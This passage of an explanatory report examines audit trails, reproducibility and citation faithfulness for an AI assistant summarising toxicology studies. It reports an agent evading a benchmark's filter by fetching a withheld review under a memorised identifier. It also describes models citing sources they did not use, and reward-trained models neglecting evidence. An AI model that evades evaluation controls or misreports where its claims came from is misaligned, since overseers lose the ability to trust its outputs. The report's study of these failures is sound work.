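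These results are encouraging but may be too favourable. The specialist's comments on a random sample of 50 articles guided the improvements, and Mortezaagha and colleagues do not say that the final scores came from different articles. If they came from the same articles, the scores partly measure how well the group fixed errors it already knew about. The two reviewers also worked together and knew what they were assessing, and the group had no independently prepared answer key. Fields that an article did not report counted as ineligible. Read literally, this rule would exclude one of the worst errors, when the model invents a value for something the article never mentions.

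The group did not compare its system with a rival, or with the same model working without a schema. Both columns of the table come from versions with schemas, so the gain shows the value of clear definitions, not of using a schema at all. The group compares the 11 seconds with 30 to 40 minutes for manual extraction. It acknowledges that an expert still has to verify the output, but it did not time that check.

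Most of the missing evidence was in dense tables or complex figures, and complex tables were also among the main sources of the remaining errors. This is a problem for substance X because toxicologists usually find doses and effects in tables. Linking to a supporting sentence doesn't work well for a number in a table, so for doses it would be better if a link could lead to a single cell.

A smaller flaw in the record-keeping is that the software computes its hash from the file's name or path, not its contents. If someone replaced the study report with a revised version under the same name, the hash would stay the same, and the extracted values would appear to come from the new file.

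### What goes into the audit trail

Source links are for people reading the summary, while the audit trail is for anyone who later wants to know what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design for an audit trail and provides a small open-source program to show that the design works.

Their trail lists events in chronological order. Software automatically records technical events, such as registering a dataset, running an evaluation, releasing a new version, or changing the prompt or retrieval settings. People enter the decisions. An approval allows something to go ahead, a risk waiver permits an exception to the normal controls, and an attestation formally states something, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each decision entry includes the owner, reasons, scope and any conditions.

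The audit trail covers more than the edits to a summary, which can help a company find related errors. Suppose the toxicologist notices the wrong dose in statement 140 on 18 November. The trail shows that someone changed the instructions for reading tables on 12 November. The company then knows to recheck every dose the assistant has extracted since 12 November, including those in other projects.

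All events share a set of core fields, to which each sector can add its own. A company could record the correction of statement 140 like this (the values are invented and the hashes shortened):

```
{
  "event_id":      "evt-004812",
  "timestamp":     "2026-11-18T15:42:07Z",
  "system":        "tox-summary-assistant",
  "actor":         "toxicologist-07",
  "event_type":    "StatementCorrected",
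  "model_id":      "vendor-model-2026-09-30",
  "dataset_id":    "substance-X-reports-v3",
  "deployment_id": "tox-summary-12",
  "details": {
    "statement":     140,
    "old_value":     "10 mg/kg/day",
    "new_value":     "1 mg/kg/day",
    "source_span":   "report 17, page 34, table 6, bottom row",
    "source_hash":   "b81f...",
    "support_check": "partial",
    "reason":        "Table shows liver changes at 10 mg/kg"
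  },
  "prev_hash":     "5e0c...",
  "curr_hash":     "91ad..."
}
```

The storage is append-only, which means that people and programs can add entries but not change or delete them.

The last two fields make tampering visible. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on everything before it. If someone changes the old value in the log from 10 to 1 to hide the model's mistake, the entry no longer matches its own hash. If they recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy in the next entry, and so on to the end of the log. To check the log, an auditor runs a program that recalculates the hashes from the first entry, which has the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash, and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

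In *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification*, Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues (2026) built a hash chain for almost four million records of conversations with language models. They then tampered with it in five ways, and their software detected all of them. The main weakness, they point out, is that someone who controls the entire log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which leaves the chain consistent. Cutting off the most recent entries also leaves a valid chain.

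A company can fix this by regularly depositing a recent hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service, so that an inspector can check the chain against it. Without such a deposit, the chain mainly protects against people who can edit only single entries, and an inspector has to trust whoever runs the server.

Both designs can also save space and protect privacy by storing hashes instead of the text. In the study by Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues, the hash records took up about an eighth as much space as the conversations. Regulated work also requires the text itself, because nobody can recover a text from its hash. A hash of the model's answer can prove that an archived document is that answer, but only if the company has kept the document.

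### A record is not a rerun

Storing only the question and the documents, then running the assistant again if an inspector asks, does not reliably reproduce the original answer. To reduce variation, developers can set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero so that it always takes the most likely token. They can also fix the starting point of the random number generator and process one request at a time. Studies cited in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) still found different outputs from identical prompts. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the steps of the same calculation in a different order can give a slightly different result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and this choice affects the rest of the sentence.

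After three years, changes to the models and documents would be a bigger problem than variation between runs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that vendors change their commercial services without notice, so outputs differ over time. Vendors also retire models, so the version that wrote statement 140 may no longer exist. Databases add studies and journals correct or retract papers, so a search run in 2026 will return different results in 2029.

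A company can depend less on a vendor by using an open model and keeping a copy of it. In *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026) write that open models offer more local control, better access to logs and better reproducibility, while proprietary models follow schemas more strictly. Even a stored copy may not produce the same words again, for the reasons above.

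Reruns are useful for testing how stable an answer is. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out that runs need not be identical, as long as they agree on the properties that matter for the process. It makes no difference whether the model writes "caused no harm" or "had no adverse effects". But if seven runs out of ten give a NOAEL of 1 and three give 10, the toxicologist should look at the table before signing. A rerun in 2029 that gives 1 still doesn't explain why the 2026 summary had 10.

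To explain that, the company has to reconstruct what happened from stored material. The most important item is the model's raw output, exactly as it arrived. Most of the later steps can be ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Mortezaagha and colleagues report that when their pipeline receives identical responses from the model, the merging and the final tables come out identical. An auditor with the raw output can replay those steps. If a check uses a language model, the company needs to store that check's output too.

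Drawing on Frutuoso's checklists, the outputs that Luechtefeld and Hartung require of each stage, and the event fields of Ojewale and colleagues, a company would need to keep roughly the following for statement 140:

| What the company stores | What an inspector can find out |
|---|---|
| The original files, with a hash of their contents | Which version of the study report the company used |
| The parsed text and the parser's version | Whether the table was already wrong before it reached the model |
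| Search queries, databases, dates and reasons for exclusion | Which studies the company looked for and which it left out |
| The retrieved passages in order, with the retrieval settings | Whether page 34 was in the prompt |
| The full prompt, model version, settings and date | What instructions the model had |
| The raw output | What the model wrote before anyone edited it |
| Claims, source spans and the results of automatic checks | Whether the software flagged the statement |
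| Unit conversions and their assumptions | How a concentration in feed became a dose |
| Every edit and decision, with name, time and meaning | Who changed or accepted the statement, and when |

With all of this, an inspector could probably find the cause of the wrong dose in an afternoon. They would compare page 34 with the parsed text and see the shifted row. If the parsed text was correct and page 34 was in the prompt, the fault lies with the model and is harder to explain. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail shows the order of events, not what caused them. An inspector could prove from the log that the model received page 34 and then wrote 10, but not how the page affected that number.

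A log also cannot guarantee that its entries are accurate. The hash chain protects an entry only from the moment someone writes it, so it protects false entries as well as true ones.

An approval of statement 140 would show only that someone with the toxicologist's login pressed a button. The company could also log whether the toxicologist opened the link and how long page 34 stayed on the screen. Such data can expose a bad review, such as 40 approvals in two minutes with no links opened. They are much weaker evidence of a good review, because a page can stay open while its reader is on the phone. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that audit logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers. The company would have to show the toxicologist a wrong dose to find out whether they would notice it.

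## How often do the cited sources support the statements attached to them?

The number of bad statements the toxicologist has to catch depends largely on how often a cited source fails to support the statement attached to it. In published studies of medical and scientific assistants, sources support the statements between 13% and 94% of the time. Differences between the systems explain only part of that range. Researchers also differ in what they count as a statement, how much text they take a citation to cover, and who decides whether the source supports it.

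All these rates are meant to measure citation correctness, which is whether the cited source supports the statement. They are not meant to measure whether the model used the source, or how often it cites papers that do not exist.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of statements that are supported by their cited sources, with uncited statements counted as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) traces the automated versions of both measures to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark that used a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

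Suppose the summary of substance X had only five statements:

| Statement | Citations | Citations that support it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study used rats and lasted 90 days | Title page and methods section of the study report | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Substance X caused no harm at 10 mg per kg | Page 34 of the report, which gives 1 mg | 0 of 1 | No |
| Rats had liver changes at 100 mg per kg | Page 34, and a review of another chemical | 1 of 2 | Yes |
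| Substance X caused no mutations in bacteria | Report of the bacterial test | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Rats excrete most of the dose within two days | None | None | No |

Sources support three of the five statements, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support the statements attached to them, so precision is 67%. Some papers report the share of *cited* statements that have support, which is three out of four, or 75%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of these three figures.

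Improving one measure at the expense of another is also easy. If the assistant cited only the report of the bacterial test, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. Every statement has the same weight, so an error in the length of the study counts as much as an error in the NOAEL, although only the NOAEL determines the exposure limit.

Researchers also have to decide how to count partial support. If a source confirms the dose in a statement but not the duration, they can count the whole statement as unsupported under a strict standard or as supported under a lenient one. This decision can affect the reported support rate more than the choice of model does.

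### Rates for medical assistants and research agents

Most of these studies use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether a source supports a statement. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers, used this method and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by the web pages they cited. This figure may overstate the problem, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response. If a response has ten statements and each independently has a 93% chance of being supported, about half of all responses will fail. VERICITE, a 2026 study of medical answers, found that only a minority of cited claims followed from their sources. Whole-response scoring is less likely to explain that result, because the study checked each sentence separately.

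In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, the best models, including GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims with genuine quotes. Kimi K3 did so for 33% and the small GPT-4.1 mini for 13%. There were only two outright contradictions among about 7,000 claims that had a genuine quote.

In 87% of the cases that fell short, the model added something the quote didn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quote recommended the aspirin without mentioning the 12 weeks. Such details are often correct and appear elsewhere in the same guideline, which is why a second search for quotes found support for so many of Opus 5's claims. The strict rates are therefore better read as a measure of how often a reader has to look beyond the quote than as an error rate.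 The setting was also favourable, because the group derived each question from a guideline section that contained the answer.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. The models answered 130 research questions, and software checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reviewer who checks only that a link opens and the page is on topic would therefore be checking what these agents already do well, and not whether the page supports the statement.

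GPT-5 mini had the best result in the guideline test, at 78%, and the worst of the commercial models in this one, at 39%. The two tests define support differently, but a gap this large suggests that the rate depends on the combination of model, documents, instructions and task. A company can't assume that a vendor's advertised rate will hold for toxicology reports.

Citations supported their statements less often when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Both models have since been replaced, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones.

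Other tests of such agents give different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites support rates of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, and a best citation quality score of 65% on the DRACO benchmark. Onweller's group took some of its questions from DeepResearch Bench but found much lower support. One likely reason is that it treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so a link meant for one sentence had to support three or four. Zhang's group applied each citation only to the nearest claim.

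Training also affects how well citations support claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports the share of medical claims that had either no citation or only citations that didn't support them, as judged by GPT-5.5. The share was roughly 15% to 20% for small models with ordinary retrieval and highest, at 25%, for Search-R1, whose developers had rewarded it for right answers but not for sound evidence. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to do what the scoring rewards.

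### Numbers that measure something else

Some impressive figures do not measure citation correctness, whatever they are called. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems on their benchmark of 3,772 questions about drugs, drawn from databases such as FDA's drug labels and its reports of side effects. Their own system, DrugClaw, came first with a "faithfulness" of 89%.

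DrugAudit counts a citation as faithful if it leads to the expected database, or if its snippet shares at least two meaningful words with the reference snippet or the reference answer. For substance X, sharing "adverse" and "effects" would be enough, regardless of the dose. GPT-5 mini with no search tools scored 82% on this measure, nearly as high as the winner, although its answers scored only 0.27 out of 1 for correctness. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the cited sources support the answers.

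DrugAudit's other main measure is more useful for regulated work because it favors citations to original records, which an inspector would rather check than copies. Citing an original record, such as an FDA label or a journal article, earns full marks, and citing a site that collects data from elsewhere earns half. Most citation benchmarks don't make this distinction. DrugClaw averaged 0.92 on this measure, and the best competitor averaged 0.82.

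*A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a biomedical system, meaning that every claim had support in at least one of the passages retrieved for the question. The system did not have to cite that passage, so in the summary of substance X, a correct dose with a link to the wrong study would pass.

### Where the errors enter

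Deep-research systems usually consist of several models. One summarises web pages, another writes research notes from the summaries, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing what each component wrote with what it had received. They distinguished four kinds of error. A sentence could have no basis in the input, rest on notes that had no citation, lose its citation, or keep only some of the citations it needed.

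Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports originated in the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of these were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so in many cases the evidence existed but the correct citation was lost before the final report.

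The samples were small (20 questions, and up to about 200 sentences per component), and the judge chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, the pattern supports the advice from Bassan and colleagues to keep extraction separate from summary. Hirsch's group also told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it raw excerpts in place of another model's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points, but most of the problem remained.

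Links can also disappear after someone has checked them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), reports by OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations during revision. When Perplexity's Sonar agent reviewed and revised its own drafts, 68% of the revised reports had no citations left. If the toxicologist approves the links and then asks the assistant to shorten the text, someone has to check the links again.

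### The source says less than the statement

A cited passage can be real and relevant, and still be too weak for the sentence that relies on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, sort these overstatements into five kinds:

- **Relation.** A source reports that a side effect is more common among people who take a drug, and the statement says the drug causes it.
- **Certainty.** A source says men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the statement says they were.
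- **Scope.** A trial covered children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, and the statement is about patients with the condition in general.
- **Time.** A source describes the situation at a certain date, and the statement presents it as current. An exposure limit from 2015 that an agency has since lowered would be an example.
- **Number.** A source puts the reproduction number of Ebola, the average number of people one patient infects, at 1.5 to 2.0, and the statement says 2.0.

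The group then tested whether judge models detect claims that go slightly beyond the source. For each of 198 passages, the test used a pair of claims, one that the passage supports and a slightly stronger one that it doesn't. A judge passed if it gave the stronger claim a lower score. With an ordinary question about support, four judge models failed on 47% of the pairs. With instructions to consider how strong a claim the evidence allows, they failed on 24.5%.

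These are failure rates on examples the group selected to be difficult, and they don't show how often assistants overstate. A judge also failed if it gave both claims the same score. That rule is harsh on a judge that can only choose between full, partial and no support, but a filter that rates both claims as fully supported would let the overstatement through. The judges did best at catching claims that restated a correlation as a cause, a change that often shows in a single verb. They did worse with ranges, dates and hedges, which are all common in toxicology reports.

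This casts some doubt on the low counts of overstatement in other studies. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, about 9% of the shortfalls came from making a stronger recommendation than the source did, and about 4% from naming too broad a population. A language model did the counting and may have missed some overstatements.

### The source is about another drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes a failure in which an assistant attributes a real trial's results to the wrong drug. For example, a doctor might ask whether drug X works for a disease when the search mostly returns trials of drug Y. The assistant answers that X helped 40% of patients and links to a real trial in which Y helped 40%. Checks for invented facts and references miss this error because every figure in the answer comes from a real document.

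The researchers tested 13 models in a controlled benchmark under varying conditions. Under the hardest conditions, the models made this mistake in 8% to 87% of cases. Models that developers had trained further on medical or biomedical text made it in up to 86.7% of cases, and the researchers conclude that medical specialisation makes the problem worse.

To find the cause, the group removed clinical evidence tied to specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The wrong-drug answers disappeared, but the models then made up evidence instead. This suggests that the underlying fault is that the models answer even when the documents don't contain the answer. The type of error depends on whether the documents include evidence about another drug. A company that cleans up its document collection might therefore replace wrong-drug answers with made-up evidence, unless the assistant can also report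 that it found nothing.

Caruzzo and colleagues also measured a RAG system in actual use. Across 740 drug-disease pairs, 7.8% of answers attributed evidence to the wrong drug. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, presumably because little has been published about them and the search returns papers on older, related drugs. The 7.8% figure is more useful for planning than the benchmark's upper range, which comes from conditions designed to cause failure.

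To fix this, they propose a separate check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, 97.0% of the answers the check flagged were real errors, and it found 98.7% of all such errors. If the deployed system gave one answer per pair, about 58 of the 740 answers were wrong. At those rates, the check would find 57 of them and raise about two false alarms. They say no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

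Drug and chemical names make it hard to match statements to sources. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports that looking up abstracts by matching drug names against an index returned two for trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, although all three are widely used cancer drugs. This was partly because the index covered too few brand and generic names. Chemicals are also hard to match because one substance may have a trade name, several systematic names and a registry number, and its salts may behave differently in the body.

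A mismatch between a statement and its source isn't always an error. Toxicologists sometimes fill a gap in the data on one chemical with data on a similar one, a method called read-across, but they have to declare it and justify the similarity. Software can report that a cited study covers a different chemical, but a toxicologist has to judge whether the two are similar enough.

### The source argues the other way

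A cited passage can also mention the right substance and finding but reject the conclusion it is cited for. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) found one answer that attributed a position to a passage that explicitly disclaims it, and another that reversed the effect of a defence described in the source.

The discussion section of the report on substance X might include this sentence: "The liver changes at 10 mg per kg could be an adaptation, but they persisted after dosing stopped, so we consider them harmful." An assistant could cite it for the claim that the changes were an adaptation. If the assistant quoted the first half word for word, the quote would pass a test for genuine quotes, and a judge that received only the quote would probably accept it. To catch the error, the judge needs the full sentence and sometimes the full page.

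### Contrary evidence is missing

Checking statements one at a time cannot reveal that a study was missed, as the two-year study of substance X was. In *Position*, a paper about medical search, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer drawn accurately from its sources can still mislead, because patients may come away with a different impression than they would from reading the sources themselves.

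To measure omission, researchers need a standard for what a complete answer contains. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses Cochrane's systematic reviews as that standard. Its benchmark, SciConBench, had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. An agent receives a review's question, searches the web and writes a conclusion. Software then splits that conclusion into single facts. Recall is the share of facts in the review's conclusion that the agent's text covers. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports six of ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

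Agents will look up the Cochrane review if they can, so the group filtered it out of the search results, along with anything published later. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around the filter by requesting the article from another database under an identifier it had memorised, and the group then blocked that route. The best of the eight systems in the main test scored 0.34 on 268 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newer models, scored 0.41. The review authors' conclusions scored 0.95 under the same procedure.

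The group also audited services that people already use, this time without the filter. OpenEvidence, which many US clinicians consult, scored highest, at 0.52. Its answers covered about 52% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions, and 51% of its answers contradicted the review at least once. For Google's AI Overview, 56% of answers did.

These scores compare an answer with an expert review, not with the sources the answer cites, so they can't be compared with the support rates above. Precision also penalizes the agent for true facts that the review doesn't mention. Two doctors who judged whether a review supported or contradicted each fact agreed on only 69% of them. The omissions are harder to dismiss, because the missing facts were considered important enough to appear in the review's conclusion.

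Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of the agents' work in detail. They found failures in combining the evidence in 18 of them and failures in finding or choosing sources in 6, so a better search would not fix most of these problems. Some agents retrieved evidence that was "very uncertain" and described it with more confidence than that. Others gave effect sizes that were in none of the sources they had retrieved.

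### How much depends on the judge

Cochran's study shows how easily a support rate can be wrong. It compared two ways of answering 13 questions from 24 research papers. One was ordinary RAG. In the other, a model first rewrote the papers as a "wiki" of linked notes and then answered from those. Cochran preregistered the comparison, putting the predictions and planned analysis on public record before the judging began, but added the check of individual citations to the plan later.

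In that check, GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each claim. It initially found support for 18.9% of RAG's cited claims and 40.2% of the wiki's. Cochran then discovered that the software had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, which truncated nearly all the RAG passages but not the wiki's shorter excerpts. When GPT-5.4 received the full passages, 57 of its 132 verdicts on RAG changed, and the share of supported claims rose to 53.8% for RAG and 41.5% for the wiki.

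Some of the 57 changes happened by chance. When Cochran reran the judge on the same shortened passages, 19 verdicts changed, so a single verdict from this judge had about a one in seven chance of changing on a rerun.

Two human annotators then checked 50 claims from each system. They agreed with each other on 94 of the 100 claims, but one agreed with the corrected judge on only 69 and the other on only 65. They found support for 78% of the RAG claims. The same citations had scored 19%, 54% and 78%, depending on how much the judge could read and whether the judge was a person. In one case the automated judge had reported a contradiction because the answer gave a risk ratio of 1.38 and the source gave 1.37. The source's table contained both numbers, for two definitions of a heart problem, and the answer had reported them correctly. A judge could easily make the same mistake with a dose table.

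Onweller and colleagues shortened web pages to 5,000 characters for their relevance check, a common way to reduce the cost of long inputs. If their fact check used the same shortened text, the cut would explain some of the low support scores.

Automated judges may agree more with human experts when they can inspect the underlying files. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a study of automated research agents, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 research projects. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that received only the transcript scored 0.53, while one that could open all the code, data and logs scored 0.75. The second judge also had more detailed instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

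Judges can still be useful. In the guideline test, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was above 0.8, but it read only short quotes, and both annotators were co-authors of the paper. A company that wants to rely on a judge should test it on the company's own documents and compare its verdicts with those of the company's toxicologists.

### What an automatic check can find

Software can reliably find statements without a citation, links that don't open and quotes that aren't in the source. It can also flag a number that appears nowhere in the cited passage, which would catch an invented dose. A judge given the full passage and a correctly parsed table should usually notice that statement 140 gives 10 where page 34 gives 1. Checking for the right substance also looks feasible, if someone maintains the list of names.

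The judges catch only some overstatements. A prompt about the strength of the evidence roughly halved their failures, so it is worth using, but they still missed a quarter of the difficult cases. Someone also has to investigate each flag. For example, if a judge reports that page 34 doesn't mention the rats' recovery after dosing, a reviewer has to find out whether another page does, and whether it matters for the limit.

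A strict judge may at least err on the safe side. In Cochran's sample, every remaining disagreement with the annotators was a false alarm, in which the judge flagged a claim that people accepted. But if the rates for RAG held for the 200 statements about substance X, the judge would flag about 92 and a person would object to about 44, so more than half of the flags would waste the toxicologist's time.

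Catching other failures requires knowledge of the field. A toxicologist can tell whether a liver change is harmful or an adaptation, whether a related chemical is similar enough for its data to apply, and whether a 90-day study supports a claim about lifelong exposure. They may also notice that a two-year study is missing. A second program could help by searching for contrary evidence.

This kind of reading is slow. The doctors who compared facts with Cochrane reviews for Jung and colleagues averaged six minutes per fact. At that pace, checking the 200 statements would take 20 hours.

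## Do citations and written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Comparing a statement with its source shows whether the statement is right, but not where the model got it. A company that finds a wrong dose in statement 140 will also want to know where the dose came from, because that determines which other statements it has to recheck. Experiments suggest that the link to page 34 and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer are both weaker evidence of this than they appear.

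### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. An auditor can check retrieval in the log and support by reading the document, but causal influence is harder to check.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed, which Wallat's group calls post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way. A model that post-rationalizes can also cite an irrelevant document, such as one about Berlin's nightlife, because it contains the word "Berlin".

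Statement 140 could have gone wrong in a similar way if the model took 10 mg per kg from a paper in its training data on a related chemical, then linked to page 34 because a column there is headed 10. If a shifted row in the parsed table caused the error instead, the page did influence the claim, but the citation still isn't faithful under the definition because page 34 doesn't support a dose of 10. A better parser would prevent the parsing error but not an error that came from training data.

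### Moving a citation with a pasted phrase

Nobody can read the causal influence off the output, so Wallat and colleagues tested something that should follow from it. If a model cites documents because it used them, adding irrelevant material to the prompt shouldn't change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. The experiment went like this:

1. Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically for RAG, answered real users' questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them.
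2. The researchers took a phrase with a citation attached, typically about four tokens long, and pasted it onto the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered document in its prompt.
4. If the phrase came up again in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model again answered Carl Weathers, citing the Nixon passage along with the two documents it had cited before.

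| Where the researchers pasted the phrase | Cases in which the phrase recurred | Cases in which the model cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The pasted words might have given the model enough information to answer the question, which would make the new citation reasonable. To check this, the group gave the model only the altered document, and the model reproduced its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases. With documents it had cited the first time, it did so in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. The altered documents were therefore mostly poor sources, but the answers were also unstable, since the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even from documents it had originally cited.

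The 57% is the share of cases in which a model cited a document that researchers had tampered with. The paper's abstract instead describes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to current RAG systems in general. The result is good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a document. It doesn't show that the model's original citations for Carl Weathers were unfaithful, and it is weak evidence of how often post-rationalization happens in normal use. The experiment also tested only one model, now well out of date, on short factual questions whose answers it had often seen in training, whereas a model is much less likely to have memorised the results of an unpublished rat study.

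### A repeat with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a control to measure how often the model would have cited the same document without the pasted text.

For a relevant document that the first answer didn't cite, the control rate is zero, because removing the pasted words restores the original prompt and, with the random element switched off, the model gives its original answer. For a document that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the result depends on the counting method. Counting any citation of that document in the new answer gives rates of 79% to 90%, but these are meaningless because the original answer already cited the document. When only citations for the statement in question were counted, the pasted words still raised the rate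 by about 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat's group describes counting by statement, so the problem with counting any citation doesn't necessarily affect its figure of 55%.

With relevant but uncited documents, the model followed the pasted words in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about ordinary web text. These rates are far below 57%, perhaps partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence. Their model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one, whereas Command-R+ could add another citation, as it did with the Nixon passage.

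The model sometimes dropped a good source. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following instructions. The prompt told it to answer from the passages, and after the pasting, the words were in the cartoon passage. The researchers did not examine the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

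The study also tested three search agents that developers had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one cited slightly less faithfully on web text. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so training for correct answers seems to do little for citation faithfulness.

Wallat and colleagues would prefer that a model cite nothing, or name "model memory" as the source, when it answers from its training. This would help in regulated work, because a toxicologist could go straight to checking those statements. But uncited statements lower citation recall, so a developer who optimises for recall has a reason to train the model to attach a source to every statement.

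### Removing the cited page

A more direct test of causal influence is to take the cited passage away. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes this score:

score = P(claim, with the passage) − P(claim, without the passage)

P is the probability that the model makes the claim. The paper calculates the score by intervening on the model's internal signals, but a company could approximate it by deleting the page from the prompt. Suppose the company runs the assistant 20 times with page 34 and 20 times without it. If 10 mg per kg appears in 18 runs with the page and 2 without, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the page clearly matters. If it appears in 18 runs with the page and 18 without, the score is zero and the page wasn't needed.

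A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the page. The report's abstract may also give 10, so either passage would be enough by itself. It might be better to change the number on a copy of page 34 to 3 and see whether the summary also changes to 3. If it does, the number almost certainly comes from that page. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have switched to other evidence or to its training. Both tests need many runs per statement, so they are better suited to investigating one important number than to routinely checking 200. The company also has to run them while the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

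### Inside a model that cites

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study what makes it cite a source. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *How Do LLMs Cite?* For each question, they ran the model once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After each change, they measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

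One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question as one that also occurs in the document, and that later stages use this mark to determine whether to cite. They had expected the values at the answer, "Kampala", to be central if citing depended on using the document, but those values were not among the most decisive.

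They also showed that the model's citations can change while its answer stays the same. When they strengthened the relevant parts of the model by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Weakening the parts that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. But the two researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot say how much the processes overlap. The main experiment also tested only one small model, with one document at a time and single facts.

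If larger models use the same shortcut, it would work poorly in toxicology. Nearly every page of a study report on a substance mentions that substance, so matching the name doesn't help identify the page with the right dose.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

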